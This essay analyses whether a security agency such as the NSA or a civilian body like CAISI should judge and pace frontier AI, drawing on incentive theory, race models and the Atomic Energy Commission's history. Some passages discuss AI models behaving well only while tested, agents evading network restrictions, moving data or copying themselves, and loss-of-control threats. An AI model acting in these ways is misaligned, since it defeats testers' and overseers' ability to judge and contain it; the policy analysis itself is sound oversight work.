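| One agency whose tasks help each other | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

When the reward for capability work rises from 1 to 1.2, the single agency stops its safety work completely because its staff gain more from capability work, even though the reward for safety has not fallen. An agency with only the safety task supplies 0.6 units of safety work, however much the other agency earns. Two agencies cost more to run because together they do more work.

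Overseers could get the same 0.6 from the single agency by raising its safety reward to 0.95, but they would need a way to tell how much safety work it had done.

### Why safety is hard to reward

Safety work succeeds when no accident happens, but careless agencies usually avoid accidents for a while too. Suppose a careful agency faces a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one faces 4 per cent. After ten years, 82 per cent of careful agencies would have a clean record (0.98^10), but so would 66 per cent of careless ones (0.96^10). A legislator who rewarded clean records would mostly be rewarding luck. The drawbacks of caution are much easier to see, because anyone can count how many weeks a review delayed a model.

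Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows why poor measurement leads to weak rewards. If the tasks do not affect each other's cost, the best reward for a task is

a = B / (1 + r·c·σ²)

Here B is the value of an extra unit of effort to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends on chance, so large rewards based on an imprecise measure are expensive. If B, r and c are all 1, a perfectly measured task should earn a reward of 1, while a task with an error variance of 4 should earn 0.2. Overseers who valued capability and safety equally could therefore reward safety much less if it was harder to measure.

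If an agency's overseers cannot measure safety at all, they can encourage it only by making the competing work less attractive, for example by reducing the reward for capability or restricting the work itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should restrict a worker's outside activities most when performance in the main job is hard to measure. Congress could apply the same idea by forbidding an agency to deploy a new model until its testers had finished. When Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two workers, the best arrangement gives one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards.

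In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies this theory to federal agencies. He predicts that they will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. He expects this even when an agency wants exactly what Congress wants, because Congress cannot be sure of the agency's intentions. It therefore judges the agency by visible results, and the agency favors the goals that produce them.

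An agency could avoid this problem by developing better measures of the neglected goal. But Biber thinks many will not, partly because public agencies pay less than private employers and attract staff by offering a mission they believe in. People who joined for one mission may have little interest in measuring another. He cites the FBI, which for years concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and neglected drug distribution and other organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and carried less risk of corruption and scandal.

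### How values can reverse a decision

An agency that puts plenty of effort into safety can still disagree with safety researchers about a slowdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slowdown would cut the risk of a serious AI accident by 2 percentage points but add 5 points to the chance of losing the lead to a rival. Suppose also that two government bodies accept these estimates but value the harms differently.

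| | Harm from an accident | Harm from losing the lead | Benefit of slowing | Cost of slowing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 100 | 20 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | Slow down |
| Body B | 100 | 60 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | Carry on |

The decision changes when the harm from losing the lead passes 40, or 0.4 times the harm from an accident. More testing could settle this disagreement only if it changed the estimates of risk. The calculation also doesn't show that Body B is wrong, because 60 might be too low if the rival would use its lead to start a war.

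A security agency will probably be closer to Body B, since its job is to protect the country from rivals. But its decision depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If the agency also gave accidents a higher value of 200, the benefit of slowing would be 4 and it would slow down. It would also slow down if doing so protected the lead, which is how officials reportedly saw the pause in encryption research.

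The same ratio is central to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models competition between AI developers. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

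A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". Losing to a rival is therefore e times as bad as a disaster. Body A has an enmity of 0.2 and Body B has an enmity of 0.6.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the model has an equilibrium, a level of safety that no team gains by changing alone:

s = µ / (e·n), up to a maximum of 1

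The variable µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams and µ = 0.4, both take full precautions if the enmity between them is 0.2. If it is 0.6, each chooses a safety level of one third, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Adding another equally hostile team would raise that chance to 78 per cent.

The information that security agencies collect about rivals also affects the danger. In the example with an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster would again rise from 67 to 78 per cent if both teams knew exactly how capable each was. On average, the leading team would cut its precautions to stay ahead of a close rival. But if it learned that it was far enough ahead, it could be completely safe without losing its lead.

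Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out much of what governments can do. The teams in it run one race with one winner, and all are equally hostile to each other. Real governments can negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, joint projects and agreements could lead to more safety than the model's equilibrium does. States may also have reasons to avoid a race. The model is most useful for showing that fear of a rival can reduce safety even when every team knows that a disaster would be worse than losing.

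### Do agencies with several purposes perform worse?

After the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf oil spill and the nuclear accident at Fukushima, critics argued that regulators had failed because they had other jobs as well. The US regulator of offshore drilling, for example, also collected oil revenue and promoted development. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) tested this explanation on 144 US federal agencies. It used scores out of 100 that the White House budget office gave government programmes between 2002 and 2008 for how well they had met their goals.

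The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other programmes scored 47.9 on average, against 56.9 for the rest. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. It was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its department. Most other combinations of programmes were not associated with significantly lower scores, so having several jobs does not by itself explain the gap.

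The next comparison gives the theory of neglect less support. Within the 38 agencies, regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes (49.0 and 48.2). If these agencies had generally sacrificed regulation to their other work, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower.

Averages could hide some neglect, because one agency might neglect regulation while another neglects its non-regulatory work. The scores also depend on written, assessed goals, while the theory predicts neglect of work that is hard to assess. But Carrigan's result counts against the popular view that agencies with two missions always neglect regulation.

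Carrigan attributed part of the gap in performance to confusion among staff, which could harm every programme at once. In surveys of federal employees, 29 per cent of staff in agencies with combined purposes strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. He could not follow agencies before and after their missions changed, so he could not rule out that some of those with combined purposes had unusually difficult jobs from the start.

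Carrigan's later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting positions towards the same people or organisations. Having to both support and restrain the same party left staff unsure of the agency's priorities. A security agency would be in a similar position if it depended on a company's models while deciding whether to hold back that company's next model.

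Biber's main case, the US Forest Service, fits the theory of neglect better. In 1960 and 1976 Congress told the service to care for wildlife, recreation and scenery as well as timber. Timber is much easier to measure than the beauty of a forest. The service kept increasing timber production into the 1980s and was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which depended on the old forests that the service was letting companies cut down.

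But President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled the service's budget were also pressing it to produce timber, so some of what looks like neglect may have been obedience. It would be just as hard to tell the two apart if a security agency hurried AI into use after the president told it to.

The service changed its priorities in the late 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had hired people with different backgrounds and partly because of outside pressure. The Endangered Species Act gives a separate body, the Fish and Wildlife Service, a say over other agencies' projects and lets citizens sue to enforce the law. Biber considers this probably the most effective way to make an agency take a neglected goal seriously, but it can be slow and expensive. At the Port of Oakland in California, several agencies with vetoes and narrow goals failed for years to settle whether and how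 dredging could go ahead.

### When one body should do both jobs

Some missions are easier to carry out together. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* recounts that supporters of the Federal Reserve's double role argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy and to lend in a crisis. The NSA could make a similar argument about AI. People whose job is breaking into foreign networks are well placed to judge whether a model can do the same, and a separate civilian tester would have to hire or borrow them.

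In the multitask model, shared expertise of this kind makes k negative. At k = −0.5, in the last row of the first table, the combined agency supplies 1.47 units of safety effort, more than twice as much as the separate one. Rewarding capability then also increases safety work. The case for splitting an agency therefore depends heavily on whether its two tasks compete or help each other, which nobody can work out from the theory alone.

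Economists also disagree about what an employer should do when tasks compete. Balmaceda (2014), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, used another simple model in which the employer cannot fully observe effort, and found that the employer should then give both tasks to one worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom were themselves cautious about their result on job design. They wrote that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks, and it leaves out tasks that help each other.

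Splitting an agency can leave the conflict between its missions for someone else to resolve. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate nuclear safety from development, but Biber points out that some goals are too closely connected to separate this way. If different agencies ran logging, mining and recreation on the same land, whoever settled their disputes would face the original conflict again. Similarly, if one agency recommended delaying an AI model and another recommended releasing it quickly, the president would have to weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of losing a lead.

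Carrigan concluded that combining missions is sometimes better than dividing them, despite the lower average scores. Separate agencies may struggle to coordinate, and politicians' preferences influence an agency's priorities however it is organised. Carrigan (2017) developed the argument in a book with the same title, which challenged the view that competing missions caused the three disasters.

### Does the theory apply to a security agency?

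The effort model applies only if capability and safety work compete inside the agency. They clearly do when the agency must decide whether to delay a model it wants to use. They compete less over preventing the theft of model weights, since better protection serves both goals. An agency could therefore be excellent at AI security but poor at deciding when to delay a model.

The incentive model also assumes that capability work brings larger or more reliable rewards than safety work. The Pentagon fits this assumption fairly well, since its AI strategy requires reports on the speed of deployment but not on failures. The NSA's internal rewards are less visible. Its leaders might value a tester who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system as highly as an analyst who uses the system against a foreign network. If so, the incentive model would predict much less neglect of safety.

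This explanation also assumes that officials respond to these rewards. Civil service rules limit how far federal pay can vary with performance, and many testers presumably care about their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who do some work without a bonus. But even a conscientious tester may depend on senior officials for staff and time, and those officials may have deployment targets to meet.

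An agency can neglect a safety mission only if it has been given one. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor NSPM-11 gives the NSA the task of preventing a company from losing control of a model during development, so the NSA would not be neglecting a mission if it ignored that risk. Splitting the agency would not help unless someone gave that task to one of the parts.

The argument about values requires that a slowdown would endanger the country's lead, and that the agency cares more about this danger than about the reduction in accident risk. Both could be true of an agency that measures safety well and has enough staff to do it, so such an agency could still refuse to slow down.

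A separate safety agency is an improvement only if it has enough political support. The figure of 0.6 assumes that the reward for safety work stays the same after the split. If politicians lost interest and the reward fell to 0.1, the new agency would supply 0.1 units of effort, slightly less than the 0.13 from the two-mission agency it replaced.

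## What is the case for giving security agencies this power?

The NSA has far more money and staff than CAISI, it sees secret intelligence about rivals and hackers, and presidents are likely to listen to it. It might even have selfish reasons to slow AI development, if a race made the United States less safe. These are good reasons to give security agencies a part in decisions about frontier AI, but weaker reasons to let them decide alone. A civilian body could use much of what they know, and their strongest expertise does not cover some of the dangers that might justify a slowdown.

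Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues made an early version of the case in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024). They wanted governments to judge for themselves what hostile people and states could do with the most advanced models, and what might happen if people lost control of a highly capable model with the wrong goals. They wrote that companies "should not grade their own homework". They also wanted officials to have emergency options ready for when AI begins to speed up its own development, and enough access to the best models to know when to use those options. Their security agenda includes loss of control, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out.

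### Can only the NSA test the top models?

CAISI also tests advanced models, so VandeHei's claim in December that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models (attack them to find out how they fail and what harm they could do) is too strong. He gave no source for it. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

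CAISI may have lost some of that ability since. A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, described a "tiny" office that had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. The head of CAISI's parent institute was also its acting director. By then, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

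It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP's figure for the 2026 financial year is higher, at about $15 million, because it includes part of a government loan. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for about 28 of them and leave almost nothing for computing.

The NSA's budget is secret. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the Maryland compound that holds its headquarters, but most of them presumably don't work on testing AI. The number who could examine a frontier model might be in the hundreds or much lower.

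| | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Tens of thousands of people at its compound; number of AI testers not public | Regular budget would cover about 28 technical employees |
| Budget | Secret | About $10 million a year; the White House asked for $28 million for 2027 |
| Clearances | Normal for its staff | Some work needs them; cleared experts from other agencies can join its tests |
| Secure computing | Runs its own classified systems | Agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings |
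| Evaluations | Results classified or unpublished | More than 40 by May 2026, some of them published; publication has since stopped |

The Energy Department's laboratories are another reason to doubt that only the NSA can do this work. Horizon notes that they were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, and that they have a large scientific workforce with some experience evaluating AI. The three nuclear weapons laboratories also have deep expertise in chemical and biological weapons, which the NSA, as a codebreaking agency, would have to get from elsewhere.

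It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the NSA has knowledge needed to test models for hacking and codebreaking abilities. To judge whether a model has found a new way into a network, a tester needs to know which ways in are already known, including those that spy agencies keep secret. Similarly, few people outside the NSA could tell how close an unpublished piece of mathematics comes to breaking a code, and most of those few work for the companies or for universities.

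By publishing its work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, CAISI warned American businesses about security weaknesses in the company's models, something it could not have done with secret tests. The Office of Senator Budd pointed to this work in June. Budd, a Republican, also praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the agency work with CAISI.

More money could close part of the gap. IFP thinks $26 million a year would fund a minimal CAISI, able to run basic tests on new American and foreign models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) described a request to Congress for slightly more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Even the $84 million that IFP recommends is about the price of one F-35 fighter. CAISI is therefore weak largely because the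 government has chosen not to fund it better, which is a poor reason to give its job permanently to another agency.

People who can test frontier models can usually earn more at the companies that build them than the $195,200 salary in IFP's estimate, so a larger budget in 2027 would not produce an experienced team that year. This is a better argument for using the NSA until such a team exists.

Even with the extra money, CAISI would not be a pure safety agency. Gates and Szakal's slides list its purposes as faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. Like the security agencies, CAISI has a dual mandate, although it has no weapons or spying operations that depend on the models it tests.

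### What skill in codes and networks leaves out

A hacking test has a fairly clear result because the model either breaks into the target or doesn't. A test for deception is much harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only while it is being tested. Testers have to build scenarios that the model mistakes for real use, search its written reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, and check whether its internal activity is consistent with its answers. Cryptographers have no special training in this. Counterintelligence officers might have useful habits of mind, but testers can run a model through the same scenario a thousand times, which is impossible with a human suspect.

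NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of the agency's AI centre, defines its subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Doing the wrong thing could include acting against a developer's intentions. But the next sentence narrows the work to protecting training data, models and abilities from digital attacks, theft and damage, which are all things outsiders do to a model.

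There is some evidence that the NSA is also interested in loss of control. In October the NSA (2026) joined CAISI, CISA and others in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions in the real world that their users did not intend. The guidance is mainly for companies testing models, and covers how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from such incidents. Its examples include agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face.

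The practices help a company notice and contain an escape, which are familiar tasks for network defenders. Deciding whether to delay a model requires predicting whether it will try to escape, perhaps without anyone noticing. Neither agency has publicly shown that it can predict this. The plans for CAISI's larger budget mention cyber, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress, but not deception or loss of control.

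Outside specialists could help, and Zelikow and colleagues named Apollo Research and METR, two non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour, as possible partners for government. But Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from a Washington think tank, includes Theo Bearman's objection that the classified benchmark has no apparent role for independent evaluators. Bearman also wanted the benchmark to take account of how well a model can do AI research by itself. Even with excellent hackers, the NSA could otherwise miss a model that was speeding up the development of its successor. O'Brien wanted the benchmark to cover models that companies never intend to release.

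### Intelligence and speed

No company can fully know who is trying to steal its models or how advanced a foreign military's models are. Zelikow and colleagues argue that some tests will need classified information, law enforcement records or data that only government systems collect. They worry especially about hostile states building AI unlike any Western product, because tests designed for American chatbots might miss its dangers.

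This is a strong reason for the testers to have access to intelligence, but it doesn't settle which agency they should work for. Zelikow and colleagues themselves approved of the arrangement then in place, in which a civilian institute in the Commerce Department (now CAISI) acted as the hub and could do classified work with the security agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group through which experts from the NSA, the Energy and Defense departments and other agencies take part in the tests. An NSA analyst who knows that a foreign service is targeting a certain model can tell a cleared colleague at CAISI.

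The analyst might hesitate to pass on a warning, though, because intelligence agencies guard their sources closely. A warning also loses detail as it passes through several offices. If the NSA did the tests itself, fewer people would need to know where the information came from.

Speed matters most in an emergency. An AI agent copying itself across the internet could do a lot of damage overnight. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, which has people trained to operate in hostile networks, and CAISI has nothing comparable. But the Commerce Department made the quickest known intervention against a frontier model in 2026, restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a day after Amazon's warning. Hugging Face contained its intruders without the NSA. In both cases a private company found the problem, and officials could act only after being told.

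Security agencies can also be slow. CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. O'Brien warned in the IAPS comments that hiring and security clearances "operate at the speed of bureaucracy" and proposed a reserve of experts with clearances who could help in a crisis.

Pacing AI development rarely requires a decision within hours. Companies plan training runs months ahead, and a hurried test is a poor basis for deciding whether a run should continue. Bearman noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and he favoured longer access before release. An agency that can disconnect a rogue system at short notice is worth having, but it need not also decide whether next year's model is too dangerous to train.

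### Who gets listened to

A request to delay a model is harder to dismiss when it comes from the NSA than from an AI safety researcher or a company. Critics can accuse the researcher of exaggerating and the company of trying to shut out competitors. Few politicians would call the NSA soft on China, and the agency would like to use the most powerful models itself. If its director told the president that a model was too dangerous to release, the warning would carry more weight because the agency would be giving up something it wanted.

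CAISI has no such standing, and officials could reportedly tell it to stop publishing. VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden work on AI had "almost certainly" helped Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, become the leader of the president's task force.

Security officials are not the only people with influence, however. The president also listened to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks. Horizon describes Bessent as one of the most active voices on AI policy after Mythos appeared, although his department had done little on the subject before. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, helped cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30, which gave the NSA less time to examine them.

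A civilian agency could gain influence in the same way, but with some drawbacks. ABC News, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, or that the centre would tone them down to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring it attention and money. The NSA faces the same trade-off, since its director also answers to the president. An agency that has the president's attention may be reluctant to use it to give unwelcome advice.

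Zelikow and colleagues would separate testing a model from deciding what to do about it. They wrote that evaluators in general "are not the right people to strike the balance" between a product's risks and its benefits, and they wanted democratic institutions to do that. On that view, the NSA's standing is a reason to let it brief the president in the plainest terms on what a model can do, but not to give its director the final decision.

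### Would self-interest make an agency slow down?

A security agency can want a slower race even if it cares little about AI safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its argument on the ordinary fears of states. Suppose one country makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. Every other country would be in danger if it lost control of the result, and at its mercy if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by secretly sabotaging a training run or bombing a data centre. A government that expects this response may decide not to try.

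Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that no nuclear power would attack another because both would be destroyed. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep that position stable, they want governments to state in advance which acts they would respond to and how, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

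A security agency that accepted this argument would advise against a headlong race, because a race would provoke attacks on American data centres. It would also worry about accidents at home. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that does first-rate AI research 100 times as fast as a person. A developer could run 10,000 copies of it at once. Even if this made AI research as a whole only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They write that if people started this process at full speed with the best safeguards available in 2025, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

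Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, the decisive military advantage it would give its owner, also makes the race dangerous. If the advantage is real and rivals know it, they have a strong motive to strike first. Racing also leaves less time to make the system controllable, and victory would give enormous power to whoever ran the project, which threatens democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same.

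Some invented numbers show how this differs from the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies say they are in. An American agency might value the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when p is above two thirds. With good intelligence, a security agency could confirm that the rival is holding back, which no civilian tester could do, and could then recommend that the United States do the same.

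But suppose the agency thinks even a temporary lead would be very valuable, and values racing alone at 5. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p however likely the rival is to hold back. The trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival no longer changes the agency's best choice. The result depends on how officials weigh a lead against a disaster, as it did for the two government bodies compared earlier.

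Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fear alone will make officials careful. They expect some officials to accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, they say that the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times higher. They also reject a voluntary halt to AI development, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

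Deterrence also works only against projects that rivals can see. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model may look much like one answering customers' questions. A government that thought it could hide the work would not be deterred, and a rival might attack a harmless commercial project by mistake. Rivals may also lose their nerve. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

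Even an agency that fully accepted *Superintelligence Strategy* could guard American data centres better and prepare to sabotage foreign ones instead of slowing down. These measures are closer to its usual work than asking an American company to wait, but they wouldn't make the company's own model safer. NSPM-11's aim of a "decisive and enduring" advantage also seems similar to what Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to resist.

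Still, self-interest has probably led to restraint at least once, when fear that China would steal the results apparently helped bring about the pause in encryption research. Security agencies may well be good at slowing work that a rival could steal. Both papers give them reasons to go further, but to act on those reasons, officials would have to believe that a lead in AI was less useful than it looked.

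### Whom does the public trust?

An order to stop training a model would cost investors a lot of money, and it would last longer if people trusted whoever gave it. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's best interests. The US military and university researchers ranked highest, with about half of respondents having a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each. Intelligence agencies and technology companies ranked slightly lower. When asked about managing AI rather than developing it, only about a quarter had that much confidence in the federal government.

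Later polls suggest that people want AI regulated but doubt that the government would do it effectively. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

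People did not have to choose between the NSA and a civilian agency in any of these questions, and all three polls came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the government's interventions of 2026. The military's good result in 2018 is also weak support for letting it regulate, because people may trust soldiers to build a weapon carefully without wanting them to decide what a software company can sell.

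## How did security bodies handle earlier dangerous technologies?

US security bodies have a mixed record with nuclear energy and encryption. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, withheld worrying reactor test results from Congress, and the NSA very probably planted a secret weakness in a civilian encryption standard. But the Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a known reactor accident that harmed the public, and the military eventually accepted locks on nuclear weapons that many officers had opposed. The better results mostly came when someone outside the operating chain used their power to stop or change the work.

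### Who should control the atom?

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against it. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, they objected to military control of research and wanted to exchange findings freely again now that the war was over. President Truman withdrew his support, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill.

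General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, opposed McMahon. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says his complaints included weak security, too small a role for the military, and civilian custody of the weapons. According to the Nuclear Museum, McMahon first wanted to exclude military control altogether, but he compromised. The act Truman signed in August 1946 created a commission of five civilians, with a military committee to advise it on defence.

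The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) continued much of the generals' work. Its first priority was weapons, and the government kept a near-monopoly on the technology. McMahon's victory is therefore weak evidence that a civilian body will put safety first.

### The breeder reactor near Detroit

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The main motive was to keep America's lead, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history by the AEC's successor. One commissioner had warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Another, Willard Libby, feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

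The AEC's two duties soon clashed. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported privately that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, before the AEC had decided whether to allow the reactor, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking in August.

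A fellow commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts the next day. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only if the committee kept it secret. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. The companies would have to settle the safety questions before switching the reactor on. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily have issued the permit, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

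Ten years later, in October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The reactor's containment kept the radiation in. The experts had been right that the design needed more study, though the AEC could fairly say that its other safeguards had worked.

In 1957 Congress gave the expert panel a permanent legal basis, made the AEC publish the panel's licensing reports, and required public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill insured reactor owners, which it badly wanted. The Joint Committee's staff considered a separate safety agency but advised against one. Their main reason was that they thought it would struggle to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work, a problem similar to the one CAISI has today.

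In Walker and Wellock's account, the agency's staff wrote careful safety rules based on the best science they had. But officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors, so promoting reactors felt more urgent. This is close to what the theory of dual mandates predicts.

### Fallout and emergency cooling

The AEC also tested nuclear weapons in the Nevada desert and advised people living nearby about the danger of fallout. In a 1957 booklet, it told them, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." In 1990 Congress apologised to people who had lived downwind and offered compensation to those with certain cancers.

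Scientists outside the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made fallout a subject of national debate. The debate also showed how little anyone knew about the effects of low doses of radiation. Expert committees then lowered their recommended exposure limits, and the AEC promptly adopted them for the nuclear industry. The committees had seen no evidence that the old limits were dangerous, so in this case public pressure made the agency more cautious than the evidence required.

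The fight over reactor cooling damaged the AEC more. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

A large reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If a big pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt and perhaps burn through the floor of the containment building. An emergency system was supposed to flood the core before the fuel melted. But according to a history of Idaho National Laboratory's work, published by the laboratory, no one had tested such a system in a large reactor, including the government's Idaho test station.

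In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break. The tests showed that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not trust the calculations it used to predict an accident, although the model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that the emergency systems would fail.

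The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. The results had come at a bad time, when electricity companies were complaining about slow licensing and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support breeder reactors. The AEC had already diverted money from research on the safety of existing designs, including a larger cooling experiment, to breeder development.

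In June 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published interim rules for emergency reactor cooling, hoping to settle the matter quickly, but it had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Dan Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, was one of its main challengers. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* calls him an unlikely person to trouble such a powerful agency. The hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules, and the agency eventually made small but important changes to them.

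The emergency systems were probably better than the small tests suggested. At Three Mile Island in 1979, they started as designed, and the core melted after operators misread the accident and cut the water to a trickle. But by then the secrecy had convinced many people that the AEC cared more about building reactors than making them safe.

### The end of the AEC

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had lost trust, which made even its sensible decisions harder to defend. Two scientists at a laboratory it funded claimed that the AEC's radiation limits could cause thousands of cancers a year. Most specialists thought the two scientists had greatly exaggerated the danger, but the AEC still proposed to cut permitted releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

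In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman soon afterwards, decided not to appeal and told the nuclear industry not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". So an agency with two missions could change direction under a new leader and pressure from a court, but many of the old disputes continued.

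On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). One new agency took over energy research and weapons, and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over safety. Critics had compared keeping these duties in one agency to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Nixon had asked for the change partly because he wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo.

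The new regulator had final authority over safety, and developers inside the same agency could no longer overrule it. It still failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together, so the regulator missed the warning despite having the independence and authority to act on it.

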